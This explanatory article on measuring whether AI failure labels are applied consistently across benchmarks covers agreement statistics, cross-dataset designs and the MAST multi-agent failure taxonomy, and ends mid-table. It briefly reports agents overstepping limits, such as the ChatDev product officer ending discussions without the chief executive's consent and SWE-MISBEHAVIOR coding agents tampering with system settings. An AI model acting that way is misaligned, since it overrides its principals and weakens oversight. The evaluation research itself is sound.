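# Consistency of AI failure categories and labels across benchmark datasets

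## What it means for failure labels to be consistent across datasets

Researchers often sort AI models' failures into named categories, such as "ignored another agent's input" or "hate speech", and count them. The categories, together with their definitions and rules of use, form a labelling scheme, often called a taxonomy. Researchers tend to apply the same scheme to several benchmark datasets (fixed collections of tasks or texts for testing models) and compare how common each category is in each. The labels are consistent if raters apply each category in the same way to every dataset. If they don't, a difference in the counts may not reflect a difference in the failures.

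*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) defines a category of failure in mathematical reasoning in which the model notices a required part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misapplies it. If researchers applied this category to two benchmarks, it might account for 30% of a model's failures on a set of school mathematics problems and 60% on a set of travel-planning tasks. (Both benchmarks and both figures are invented.) The difference could arise because planning tasks make the model lose track of conditions, but it could also have several other causes.

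### Where the gap can come from

The model may really fail differently on the two benchmarks. Even then, comparing the figures requires care because each is a share of failures, not of tasks. For example, the model might fail 40 of 100 mathematics problems, dropping a condition in 12 of them, and fail 20 of 100 planning tasks, also dropping a condition in 12. The shares would be 30% and 60% because the model made more mistakes of other kinds in mathematics, even though it dropped conditions equally often per task.

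Raters may read the definition differently because the word "noticed" is open to interpretation. One rater might require a sentence in which the model restates the condition, while another might accept a number from the condition in a table.

Labelling instructions can differ even when the definition looks the same. Beesetty asked a language model and human reviewers to make the same judgement but gave them different instructions. The model's prompt covered parts of a problem that the solver had "noticed or invented", and Beesetty instructed the model to look for evidence of every category in the scheme. The human reviewers read a definition that covered only noticing, saw an example, and answered one yes-or-no question. Researchers who used the wider wording on one benchmark and the narrower wording on another would be counting two categories under one name.

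Some benchmark items are defective. In one problem that Beesetty examined, the source text has eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes, but in the Chinese translation every apartment is vacant. The correct answer to the Chinese version is 500, but the answer in the key is still 40. A model that solves the Chinese problem correctly is therefore marked wrong, and a rater who relies on the key may well conclude that the model overlooked a condition.

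The items in the two datasets may also have been selected differently. For most languages, Beesetty left very long solutions out of the human review to limit reading time, and a long solution has more places where a condition can go missing. Selection matters even more for databases of real-world incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, record it and report it, and the report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. A shocking chatbot reply in English passes these filters easily, while they probably exclude a credit-scoring model that slowly disadvantages certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

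### The parts of a labelling effort

Any labelling effort consists of items, a scheme, raters, instructions, and a rule for reducing several labels to one. Changing any of these can change the label counts.

The items that receive labels can be prompts, model responses, incident reports or traces. A trace is the full record of what a model or group of agents wrote and did on one task. Researchers also have to choose the unit of annotation, which is what the label describes. It can be the prompt alone, the response alone, the pair, one step or the whole trace. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a safety dataset, had annotators label whole exchanges and then derived separate labels for prompt and response. If a user asks for hateful material and the model refuses, the exchange and the prompt are labeled unsafe, but the response is labeled safe. *DT-Guard* (2026), which presents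 a safety filter, also keeps prompt-level and response-level samples apart. The choice of unit can change the failure rate. If a model drops a condition in one step of a fifty-step trace, the failure rate for that trace is 2% when counted by step but 100% when counted by trace.

AI incident databases also differ in what one record represents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically gathers news articles and groups them within a rolling four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an article appearing a week later may become a separate record of the same event. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on public submissions and human editors, who sometimes file a cluster of related events as one record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies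 deciding when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, as an unsolved problem. Comparing such sources requires explicit rules for what is included and what one record represents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sets out this requirement for its own collection of failures by AI agents.

Two schemes can use the same word for a category but define its boundaries differently. Ghosh and colleagues keep harassment separate from hate. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) puts hate speech, discrimination and harassment into one category, which will tend to collect more items simply because it is broader. Schemes also differ in how they treat items that don't fit the named categories. Annotators for *AEGIS2.0* could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words, while Beesetty's scheme has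 a residual category for failures that show no evidence of belonging to any other category.

Raters are the people or models that assign the labels. A language model used as a rater is called an LLM judge. In many projects, human experts label a small number of items, and an LLM judge then labels the thousands that the experts don't have time to read.

The instructions given to raters can raise or lower the counts even when the definitions stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to pick the smallest set of categories that fits a text. Beesetty prompted the judge to look for evidence of every category in turn, which gives a rater more chances to find one that applies.

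An item can fit several categories, so a project that reports one label per item needs a rule for choosing it. Beesetty's classifier tested the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match. Under this rule, a solution that both drops a condition and contains an error that spreads through later steps gets whichever of those two labels comes first. When several raters label the same item, the project also needs a rule for combining their votes. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh and colleagues had three LLM judges label responses. They took the majority verdict on whether a response was safe, but kept every hazard category that any judge named. They also let annotators mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution" and counted these as safe in their experiments. A developer who wanted a stricter filter could count them as unsafe, which would raise the share of unsafe items even though the raters' labels stayed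 the same.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When authors write that a scheme is reliable or consistent, they may be answering any of these questions:

- Do raters agree with one another on one dataset?
- Does their agreement stay as high on another dataset?
- Does the category pick out the same thing in both?

Researchers usually measure the consistency of labels within a single dataset with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. High agreement within one dataset is little evidence that labels are consistent across datasets. For example, one team of two raters might label 100 failures on the mathematics problems, while a different team of two labels 100 failures on the travel plans. In each team, the two raters might give the same label to 95 of the 100 failures.

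The teams have, however, settled on different readings of "noticed". The mathematics team marks a solution only if the model wrote the condition down and a later step went against it. The travel team assumes that the model noticed everything in the user's request, so it marks any plan that breaks a condition. The travel team marks 60 plans, and the mathematics team marks 30 solutions. When the mathematics team reads the 60 marked travel plans, it marks only 30 of them, because in the other 30 the model never mentioned the condition. By its reading, the category covers 30% of the failures on both benchmarks. Neither team could have discovered this from its own agreement figures, so they needed a shared sample, which is a set of items that the raters of every dataset have labelled.

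Raters can agree on a shared sample even when a label covers different failures in each dataset. Suppose both teams adopt the strict reading, but the travel-planning software makes the model copy out all the user's conditions before it starts. Every condition is then "written down", so all four raters will agree that any plan that breaks one qualifies. In the mathematics problems, the category picks out conditions that the model had taken up and then lost, but in the travel plans it also includes conditions that the model copied and perhaps never used. Because the raters agree, someone has to examine what the label stands for in each setting to see this difference.

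A label can appear at the same rate in two datasets without being applied consistently. Beesetty notes that two raters can report similar totals for a label while disagreeing about which items it applies to. If one rater marks the first 30 traces in a set and the other marks the next 30, both report the same percentage even though they marked none of the same traces.

### Four kinds of scheme

Schemes for agent failures describe how a model, or several models working together, went wrong over a long task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 categories. One category, "Ignored other agent's input", covers an agent that disregards or does not adequately consider what another agent has told it. Raters label traces, which are records of a system's run, and the traces used to build MAST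 averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. Raters have to infer causes from these records, which is hard. If information goes missing, for example, one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation. MAST has a separate category for each of these causes.

Schemes for reasoning errors apply to a single model's written solution to a problem. Besides the dropped condition, Beesetty's scheme includes "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are correct but a later step introduces an error that carries through the rest. The answer is often easy to check against a key, but assigning a category requires a judgement about how the model arrived at that answer.

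Safety hazard labels are different because they name the kind of harm a text involves, whether or not a model has made a mistake. For example, the "Hate/Identity Hate" label in *AEGIS2.0* can apply to a prompt that a person wrote and no model has answered.

Incident harms are real-world events that raters know only through news articles, legal filings and similar reports. The harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology includes financial loss as a category and separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Sidhu and colleagues contrast harm-based schemes with those that classify incidents by cause, and observe that the same database can use both because harm and cause are separate questions.

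### Who compares datasets, and for what

Developers compare failure counts to choose what to fix. Cemri and colleagues offer MAST for this purpose. A developer runs an LLM judge over a system's traces, sees which categories are most common, changes the design, and checks which failures disappeared and which are new. In ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company, the product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. The category "Disobey role specification" suggested changing the workflow to give the chief executive the last word. Comparing counts across systems is riskier. Cemri and colleagues warn that their profiles of different systems may come from different tasks and benchmarks, so the profiles should not be used to rank the systems. A developer who trusted the invented 60% figure might build a memory aid for the travel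 planner when the only problem was how the raters interpreted "noticed".

Builders of safety filters, which screen what users send to a model and what the model sends back, need training and test data that cover many hazards. No single public dataset covers them all, so builders pool several. They want categories as well as a verdict of safe or unsafe, partly because, as Ghosh and colleagues argue, a system that blocks a request usually has to give the user a reason. But the datasets use different labelling schemes. One remedy is label mapping, which uses a fixed table to translate old labels into a new scheme without anyone rereading the items. The other is relabelling, in which raters read the items again. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a combination of the two. The developers first map the old labels, have a model check each result against the new definitions, and relabel the items that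 fail.

Organizations that track AI incidents want to know which harms are growing, a need that government institutes, companies and researchers all expressed in interviews with Mengesha and colleagues. Raw incident counts are a poor measure of this, because they can rise with press attention or wider use of AI as well as with more harm per use. Counts are also harder to interpret when datasets use inconsistent categories or different rules for which events to include. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' own risk disclosures, pooled AIM with AIID and a third repository, AIAAIC. Because AIM also lists hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm, the researchers first had to check each of its reports for harm that had actually occurred.

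Researchers differ on how far failure labels can be compared across datasets. Cemri and colleagues hold that a scheme with clear definitions, refined until experts agree on them, can be applied unchanged to new systems and tasks. Beesetty argues that the labelling procedure can largely determine the share of failures in a category, so researchers have to establish that the category is reliable before they compare its rate. Mo and colleagues hold that old labels do not translate cleanly, so researchers need to relabel each dataset, or refit the categories to its contents, before comparing counts.

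## How agreement is measured within one dataset and between two

Most of the evidence on whether failure labels can be compared across datasets consists of agreement statistics. Most of these statistics describe a single set of items, so comparing two datasets requires other statistics and usually another round of labelling.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the labels are worthless. If two raters each mark a random 5% of a set of traces, they will agree on about 90% of them, because both leave most traces unmarked.

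Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the raw agreement. Expected agreement is what the raters would reach if each assigned "yes" labels at random, but at their own actual rate. The denominator of κ is the largest possible improvement on chance. A κ of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, 0 no better than chance, and a negative value worse than chance.

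The table below comes from Beesetty, who had an LLM judge and human reviewers decide whether each of 142 failed solutions contained a dropped condition.

| | Reviewers: yes | Reviewers: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: no | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of 142 items, or 50.7%. Based on their totals, the agreement expected by chance is (94 × 52 + 48 × 90) / 142² = 45.7%. So κ = (0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093, or about 9% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

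The table also shows the direction of the disagreements, which κ leaves out. Of the 70 disagreements, 56 are items that only the judge marked. Careless raters would disagree in both directions about equally often, so the imbalance suggests that the judge had a lower threshold for "yes". This affects comparisons of counts, because on the same 142 items the category covers 66% of failures by the judge's labels and 37% by the reviewers'.

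### Other coefficients and the verbal scale

Several other statistics appear in reports on labelling. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys most of them.

- Fleiss' kappa works with more than two raters and estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement, and it can handle missing labels and ordered scales.
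- PABAK, or prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets expected agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no label, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus one.
- Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that falls, instead of rising, as one label becomes dominant.

On the 142 items, Fleiss' kappa is 0.013, alpha is 0.017, PABAK is 0.014 and AC1 is 0.015. All four are lower than Cohen's κ because they treat the gap between the judge's 66% and the reviewers' 37% differently. Cohen's formula uses each rater's own rate, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. The other formulas use a single rate for both raters, or none, and put expected agreement at about 50%. James describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's κ when two raters label every item, but the two can differ when the raters say "yes" at different rates. The choice of coefficient makes no substantive difference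 here because all of them are close to zero.

Researchers often describe κ in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These boundaries don't follow from the formula for κ, and researchers don't all use the same ones. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several LLM judges to confirm failures found by automated attacks on a model, describes 0.6 to 0.8 as "moderate", while Landis and Koch call that range "substantial".

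A fixed scale also ignores the difficulty of the task. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo note in *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) that journals often expect a κ of at least 0.6, while raters judging the toxicity of online discussions typically reach only 0.2 to 0.4. Requiring 0.6 would rule out most toxicity datasets without showing whether better raters or clearer instructions could have raised agreement. Changing the coefficient doesn't solve this problem. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha-like coefficients that weight some disagreements more heavily than others in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, but they warn that the resulting values are even harder to interpret.

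### Why kappas from two datasets cannot simply be compared

Suppose that on every dataset, two raters each have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that they mark 90% of the items that truly belong to a category, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that they leave 90% of the other items unmarked. Their mistakes are independent. On any item, both are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01, so they agree on 82% of items regardless of how common the category is. But their κ depends heavily on prevalence, the true share of items in the category.

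| True share | Share each rater marks | Raw agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 26% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 14% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 11% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 |

If two raters each label 90% of items correctly, whether or not the category applies, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items. When the category truly applies to 5% of items, each rater marks 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14% of them. Expected agreement is then 0.14² + 0.86² = 75.9%, and κ is (0.82 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759), or about 0.25. When the category applies to 50% of items, expected agreement is 50% and κ is 0.64. Comparing the two κ values could suggest that the raters applied the category much more carefully to the second dataset, although their error rates were the same in both.

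The example also shows how errors distort the counts. Of the 14% of items that a rater marks in the 5% dataset, 4.5 percentage points are true cases and 9.5 are false alarms. Differences between datasets shrink as well: true shares of 5% and 10% appear as 14% and 18%, so a category that is twice as common looks only about 1.3 times as common. If researchers know the error rates, they can undo the distortion:

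true share = (marked share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05. But researchers need trusted reference labels to learn the error rates. They need these labels for each dataset, because a rater may be less accurate on one than on another.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high raw agreement and low κ as a paradox in 1990, and AI researchers often cite them to explain disappointing values. The drop in κ for a rare category in the table is only partly an artefact, because a rater's "yes" labels also become less reliable. When the true share is 50%, nine in ten of those labels are correct, but when it is 5%, fewer than a third are. AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76 over the same change, so it is a poor guide to whether an individual "yes" label can be trusted. A fall in κ, however, does not necessarily mean that the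 raters have become less skilled.

Published figures show the same pattern. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to put LLM judges' verdicts on different questions onto one scale, human annotators said "yes" to a criterion called "Complete" in only 11.8% of cases. Their κ was 0.411, but their AC1 on the same answers was 0.846. The formulas for the two statistics imply that the annotators agreed on roughly 88% of cases.

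A more extreme case appears in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents overstep their boundaries. Several LLM judges had a κ near or below zero with human annotators on some categories. After reading the judges' reasoning, the researchers attributed most of the negative values to the rarity of violations such as tampering with system settings. In an invented example, a judge and a human each flag three of 100 traces, with none in common. They agree on 94% of the traces, but chance alone would give 94.2%, so κ is slightly negative. The rarity of the category explains the negative κ, but the high raw agreement is not reassuring, because the judge and the human found no violations in common. A sample like this can't show whether the judge can recognise a violation.

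*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures to help separate real inconsistency from the effects of a dominant label. For a rare category, publishing the whole two-by-two table is even more useful because it shows how many "yes" labels the raters shared.

Datasets can differ in more than prevalence. Wong and colleagues list item difficulty, the clarity of the guidelines, the raters' qualifications and the ambiguity of the task, all of which affect a single agreement figure at once. Datasets may also report different measures, such as the agreement between single annotators or the reliability of a panel's average grade. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grades was 0.571, but the average grade of a panel had a reliability of 0.802, because individual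 errors partly cancel out. A dataset that published only the panel figure would therefore look more reliable than one that published only the single-annotator figure, even if the annotators were equally good.

### Agreement between two labelling efforts

Wong and colleagues propose measuring agreement between labelling efforts directly. Two groups of raters label the same items under conditions that differ in some way, such as the city they work in or the guidelines they follow. The researchers then calculate cross-kappa, which compares each rater only with raters from the other group:

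cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Cross-kappa compares the observed disagreement between two groups' labels with the expected disagreement. To find the observed disagreement, pair every label one group gave an item with every label the other group gave it, calculate the share of pairs that differ, and average this share over all items. The expected disagreement is the share of pairs that differ when the groups' labels are paired across the whole set, whether or not the two labels belong to the same item. With one label per item from each group, cross-kappa is the same as Cohen's κ.

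For example, the two invented teams who read "noticed" differently both mark the same 30 of the 100 travel plans. Only the travel team marks another 30, and neither team marks the remaining 40. If each team gives one label per plan, observed disagreement is 30%. Expected disagreement is 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54%, so cross-kappa is 1 − 0.30 / 0.54 = 0.44. Within the travel team, two raters who agree on 95 of 100 plans and each mark about 60 have a κ of 0.90. The drop from 0.90 to 0.44 shows that the two teams interpret the word differently.

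A low cross-kappa doesn't always mean that two groups understand a category differently. If the raters within each group often disagree, they will also disagree with outsiders. Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by the agreement that the groups' internal reliability would allow:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(IRR_X × IRR_Y)

Normalised cross-kappa is the agreement between groups X and Y (cross-kappa) divided by √(IRR_X × IRR_Y), where IRR, or inter-rater reliability, is the chance-corrected agreement within one group. If cross-kappa is 0.30 and the two reliabilities are 0.40 and 0.50, the normalised value is 0.30 / √0.20 = 0.67. If one labelling effort reproduced the other perfectly, cross-kappa would equal the internal reliabilities and the normalised value would be 1, however unreliable the individual raters were. The formula adapts a correction that the psychologist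 Charles Spearman devised in 1904 for correlations between imprecise measurements.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on videos of facial expressions. Raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest used the same labelling platform and gave each video a yes-or-no judgement for each of 30 emotions and for "unsure". The dataset contains 3,939,418 judgements of 38,499 videos, and each video had at most two raters from each city. The table shows some of the results.

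| Label | Cities | Internal reliabilities | Cross-kappa | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.02, 0.44 | 0.21 | 2.31 |

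For sadness, raters agreed with people in the other city almost as well as with people in their own. Agreement on awe was very low within both Mexico City and Budapest, which suggests that much of the disagreement between the two cities reflects how hard their raters found the label rather than a difference between the cities. For contentment, the labels from Kuala Lumpur had no detectable agreement with those from Mexico City, and cross-kappa with Budapest was also about zero (−0.01). Yet raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another better than raters in either of the other cities did, so their labels would have looked the best by internal reliability alone.

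The internal reliabilities varied a good deal between cities. For "contemplation" they were 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. Wong and colleagues attribute this entirely to the raters, since the videos, platform and questions were the same. That is a little less certain because they report that raters covered 13,422 videos in Kuala Lumpur and 27,666 in Budapest. Some of the variation could come from the videos unless each city received a random selection.

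The value of 2.31 for shame shows a weakness in the normalisation, because a normalised cross-kappa should not exceed 1. The internal reliability in Mexico City was only 0.02, and dividing by a number that small magnifies sampling error. Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals and the behaviour of cross-kappa for very rare labels to future work. Rare labels are common in failure data, so researchers who use the normalised value for them should check that the internal reliabilities are well above zero.

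A high normalised value also doesn't guarantee similar counts. Suppose 5% of items truly belong to a category. Raters in both groups have 90% sensitivity, but specificity is 90% in the first group and only 75% in the second. The first group will mark 14% of the items and the second 28%. Cross-kappa is 0.14, the internal reliabilities are 0.25 and 0.10, and the normalised value is 0.91, as high as for sadness in Mexico City and Budapest. The normalisation treats the second group's extra false alarms as ordinary noise, although they double its count. Researchers who want to compare rates should therefore report the share of common items each group marked as well as cross-kappa.

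### Designs for benchmarks with different items

Cross-kappa requires both groups to label the same items, but two benchmarks, such as a set of mathematics problems and a set of travel plans, normally have no items in common. Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, had a similar problem because their roughly 40 annotators, who labelled persuasion techniques in six languages, mostly read different documents. They devised a substitute measure based on word embeddings, which represent the meaning of text as lists of numbers. Such a measure assumes that texts with similar meanings should receive similar labels. This assumption is risky for reasoning failures, because two solutions can be almost identical except that one omits a condition.

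Researchers can get firmer evidence by having both teams label a shared sample, having one team relabel a sample from each dataset, or having the same rater label every item.

**A shared sample.** Both teams label some items from each benchmark. In the invented example, the teams might produce these results:

| | Mathematics failures marked | Travel failures marked |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics team | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
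| Travel team | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Without the shared sample, researchers would have only the mathematics team's 30% for mathematics and the travel team's 60% for travel. The complete table shows that the mathematics team finds 30% on both benchmarks, while the travel team finds a gap of 20 points between them. The travel team is more lenient than the mathematics team by 10 points on mathematics and by 30 points on travel. If the shared sample had come only from the mathematics benchmark, researchers would have seen only the 10-point difference. Subtracting it from the travel figure would have given 50%, still 20 points above the mathematics figure, although the mathematics team finds no such gap. The sample therefore needs items from both benchmarks.

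Having teams label a shared sample separates differences between the teams from differences between sets of items. It can't separate the effect of the people in a team from the effect of their instructions, because both change together. Separating them requires changing one at a time, as Beesetty did by giving the same model a different prompt for the same 142 items. A shared sample also can't show which team's interpretation is right.

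A single team can relabel a random sample from each benchmark under one set of instructions, which removes differences between teams and instructions from the comparison. If the team mixes the items together, a gradual change in its standards will affect both benchmarks equally. Researchers can also check whether the team's raters agree with one another much less on one benchmark than on the other. If the original labels for the sampled items are available, researchers can estimate how far each dataset's published counts differ from those the team's labels would give.

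The team may still be more accurate on one benchmark than on the other, even if its raters agree well with each other, because they may all miss the same things. The samples also have to be large enough. A random sample of 200 items contains only about ten cases of a category with a true share of 5%, so one extra missed case lowers the estimated sensitivity by about ten percentage points. Researchers can include more items that earlier raters marked, but this changes the prevalence in the sample and therefore κ. They then have to weight the items to estimate the rates in the full dataset.

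The same LLM judge, with an unchanged model version and prompt, can label every item in both benchmarks. This is cheap, eliminates sampling error, and rules out a change of rater or instructions as the cause of any gap in the counts. But a gap can still arise if the judge's accuracy depends on the material. Suppose that dropped conditions make up 30% of failures on both benchmarks and that the judge has 90% specificity on both. If its sensitivity is 90% on short mathematics solutions but 60% on long travel-planning traces, it will report 34% for mathematics and 25% for travel. Running the judge again would show whether it repeats its labels, but a judge that overlooks the same conditions each time will be perfectly consistent.

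Experts can reveal the problem by labeling a random sample from each benchmark. In this example, they would find the lower sensitivity on travel plans, and the correction formula would recover the true share: (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30. The result depends on how consistently the experts label, so the same experts should label both samples. Using an LLM judge to label everything and one human team to check it on each benchmark gives most of the benefit of both methods at a modest cost.

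### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare test scores between countries or age groups. They check for measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in the same way in each group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a position paper about giving human personality tests to language models, calls this invariance necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

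Metric invariance, a weaker form of invariance, means that each answer depends equally strongly on the underlying trait in both groups, though the starting level can differ. Strong invariance also requires the starting levels to match. For failure labels, metric invariance would let researchers say that clearer cases are more likely to receive a label in both datasets. They need strong invariance to compare how common the label is, because a lower starting level in one dataset would reduce its count even if the failures were the same.

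One way to test for invariance is to look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of answering a test question correctly because they belong to different groups. When the inconsistency lies in the person giving the marks, psychologists call it differential rater functioning. For failure labels, the test would check whether raters are equally likely to label a dropped condition in a mathematics solution and an equally clear one in a travel plan.

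Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this approach to labels from language models. They used a many-facet Rasch model, which breaks a rating down into separate contributions. Raters in their study answered ten questions about each social media comment, for example whether it insulted or dehumanised people. For each question, the model estimates how readily a rater chooses one response over the next milder one:

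log-odds of the more hateful response = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold of the response

For the same comment, a rater with higher severity is less likely to choose the more hateful response. Because severity has its own term, the model can separate the effect of a strict rater from that of a mild set of comments, which a simple count can't do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same kind of model to ratings of text summaries, separately for human and LLM raters.

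Separate models produce separate scales, so Sachdeva and Boudol also linked the two scales. They estimated the severity of nine LLMs while holding the comment and question scores fixed at values from a model of human ratings. This step used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, which served much like a shared sample. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human, meaning they more readily rated comments as hateful.

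A single adjustment for severity would not have fixed the difference, because the LLMs' severity varied with the question and with the group that a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of LLM and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. The LLMs were especially quick to apply the overall "hate speech" label but generally stricter than expected on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. In a larger set of 5,990 comments covering 14 identity groups, 82 of 126 combinations of LLM and group were significant. All nine LLMs had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their overall severity would predict, and they generally had a higher one for comments about gay people. The same LLM could therefore report different rates of hate speech in two datasets whose comments were equally hateful but targeted different groups.

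These deviations are relative to human ratings, so an even-handed LLM would appear biased if the human annotators were stricter about comments on some groups. Sachdeva and Boudol studied only hate speech, mostly in English, and compared groups of comments within one collection. Researchers could compare two benchmarks the same way by replacing the term for the targeted group with one for the dataset.

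The same study also found that LLMs can agree closely while using a scale that does not work properly. On the question about violence, the LLMs had an alpha of 0.758, which most researchers would consider good. Yet the estimated thresholds between the five response options were out of order, so a higher rating did not consistently mean a more violent comment.

The Rasch model also shows why no statistical method can make two datasets comparable if they share neither items nor raters. Suppose every item in one dataset is more hateful by some fixed amount and its raters are more severe by the same amount. The two changes cancel out in the equation, so the model predicts the same labels as before. More labels from the same separate teams would not help, because they would fit the original and shifted values equally well.

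## The case that a well-defined scheme carries over to new datasets

If the written definition of a failure category is precise enough, different raters should apply it in the same way to different datasets, and researchers could compare the counts without relabelling the data. MAST is a good test of this idea because Cemri and colleagues explain how they arrived at its categories and measured agreement at several stages.

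On this view, researchers should begin with a large number of real traces, because categories invented before looking at any failures may leave out common ones and include some that never occur. They should then define each category by behaviour that a rater can point to. If an agent repeats a step it has already finished, a rater can quote both steps, whether the task was a mathematics problem or a program repair. A rater can't point to the model "noticing" a condition unless the definition specifies what counts as noticing.

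Several raters should label the same traces separately, discuss their disagreements, and revise the definitions until they agree on traces they haven't discussed. This should remove most of the ambiguous wording. Since the definitions don't mention any particular benchmark, raters should be able to use them on another one, though people who have only read the definitions may apply them less consistently than the people who refined them.

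### From traces to categories

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from their data instead of starting with a hypothesis. They collected about 150 traces from five multi-agent systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev write software from a description, HyperAgent repairs existing code, AG2 was set up to solve mathematics problems, and the agents in AppWorld operate simulated everyday apps. The annotators wrote short descriptions of what went wrong in each trace, compared each new description with the earlier ones, and grouped those that matched. They stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure.

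Three annotators then tested the draft scheme by labelling five traces independently. Their average agreement was low (κ = 0.24). They went through the disagreements and reworded, split, merged, added and deleted categories until they agreed about every category in all five traces.

Agreement on those five traces proved little, because the annotators had settled the answers together. Cemri and colleagues compared this to testing a model on its own training data, so they drew five new traces for the next round. The average κ was 0.92 on those traces and 0.84 on five more.

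The reported κ of 0.88 is the average of these last two rounds, which together covered ten traces. An early version of the paper puts the number of traces in the agreement study at 15, but that includes the five from the first round. Readers can easily miss how small the sample was, because the published abstract mentions the κ of 0.88 in the same sentence as the analysis of 150 traces. Cemri and colleagues drew the categories from those 150 traces.

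It is also unclear whether the 0.88 applies to the final scheme. The human labels that the team released cover 19 traces in four rounds, which used 18, 17, 17 and 14 categories. If the first three rounds are the ones in the early version, the annotators reached 0.92 and 0.84 with 17 categories and cut the scheme to 14 afterwards. Merging categories usually makes agreement easier, so the final scheme may be at least as reliable. But only the fourth round would have tested it, and that round had four traces, since the earlier rounds had five each.

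### Fourteen categories in three versions

The table lists the 14 categories in their three groups, with the shares from the three versions of the paper. Each share is a percentage of all failure marks, and one trace can have several marks. The March figures come from about 150 traces, the April figures from more than 200 tasks, and the October figures from 1,642 traces.

| Category | March 2025 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
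|---|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | **37.2%** | **41.8%** | **44.2%** |
| Disobey task specification | 15.2% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Disobey role specification | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | 11.5% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 6.5% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | **31.4%** | **36.9%** | **32.3%** |
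| Conversation reset | 5.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 2.1% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | 5.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Ignored other agent's input | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 7.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
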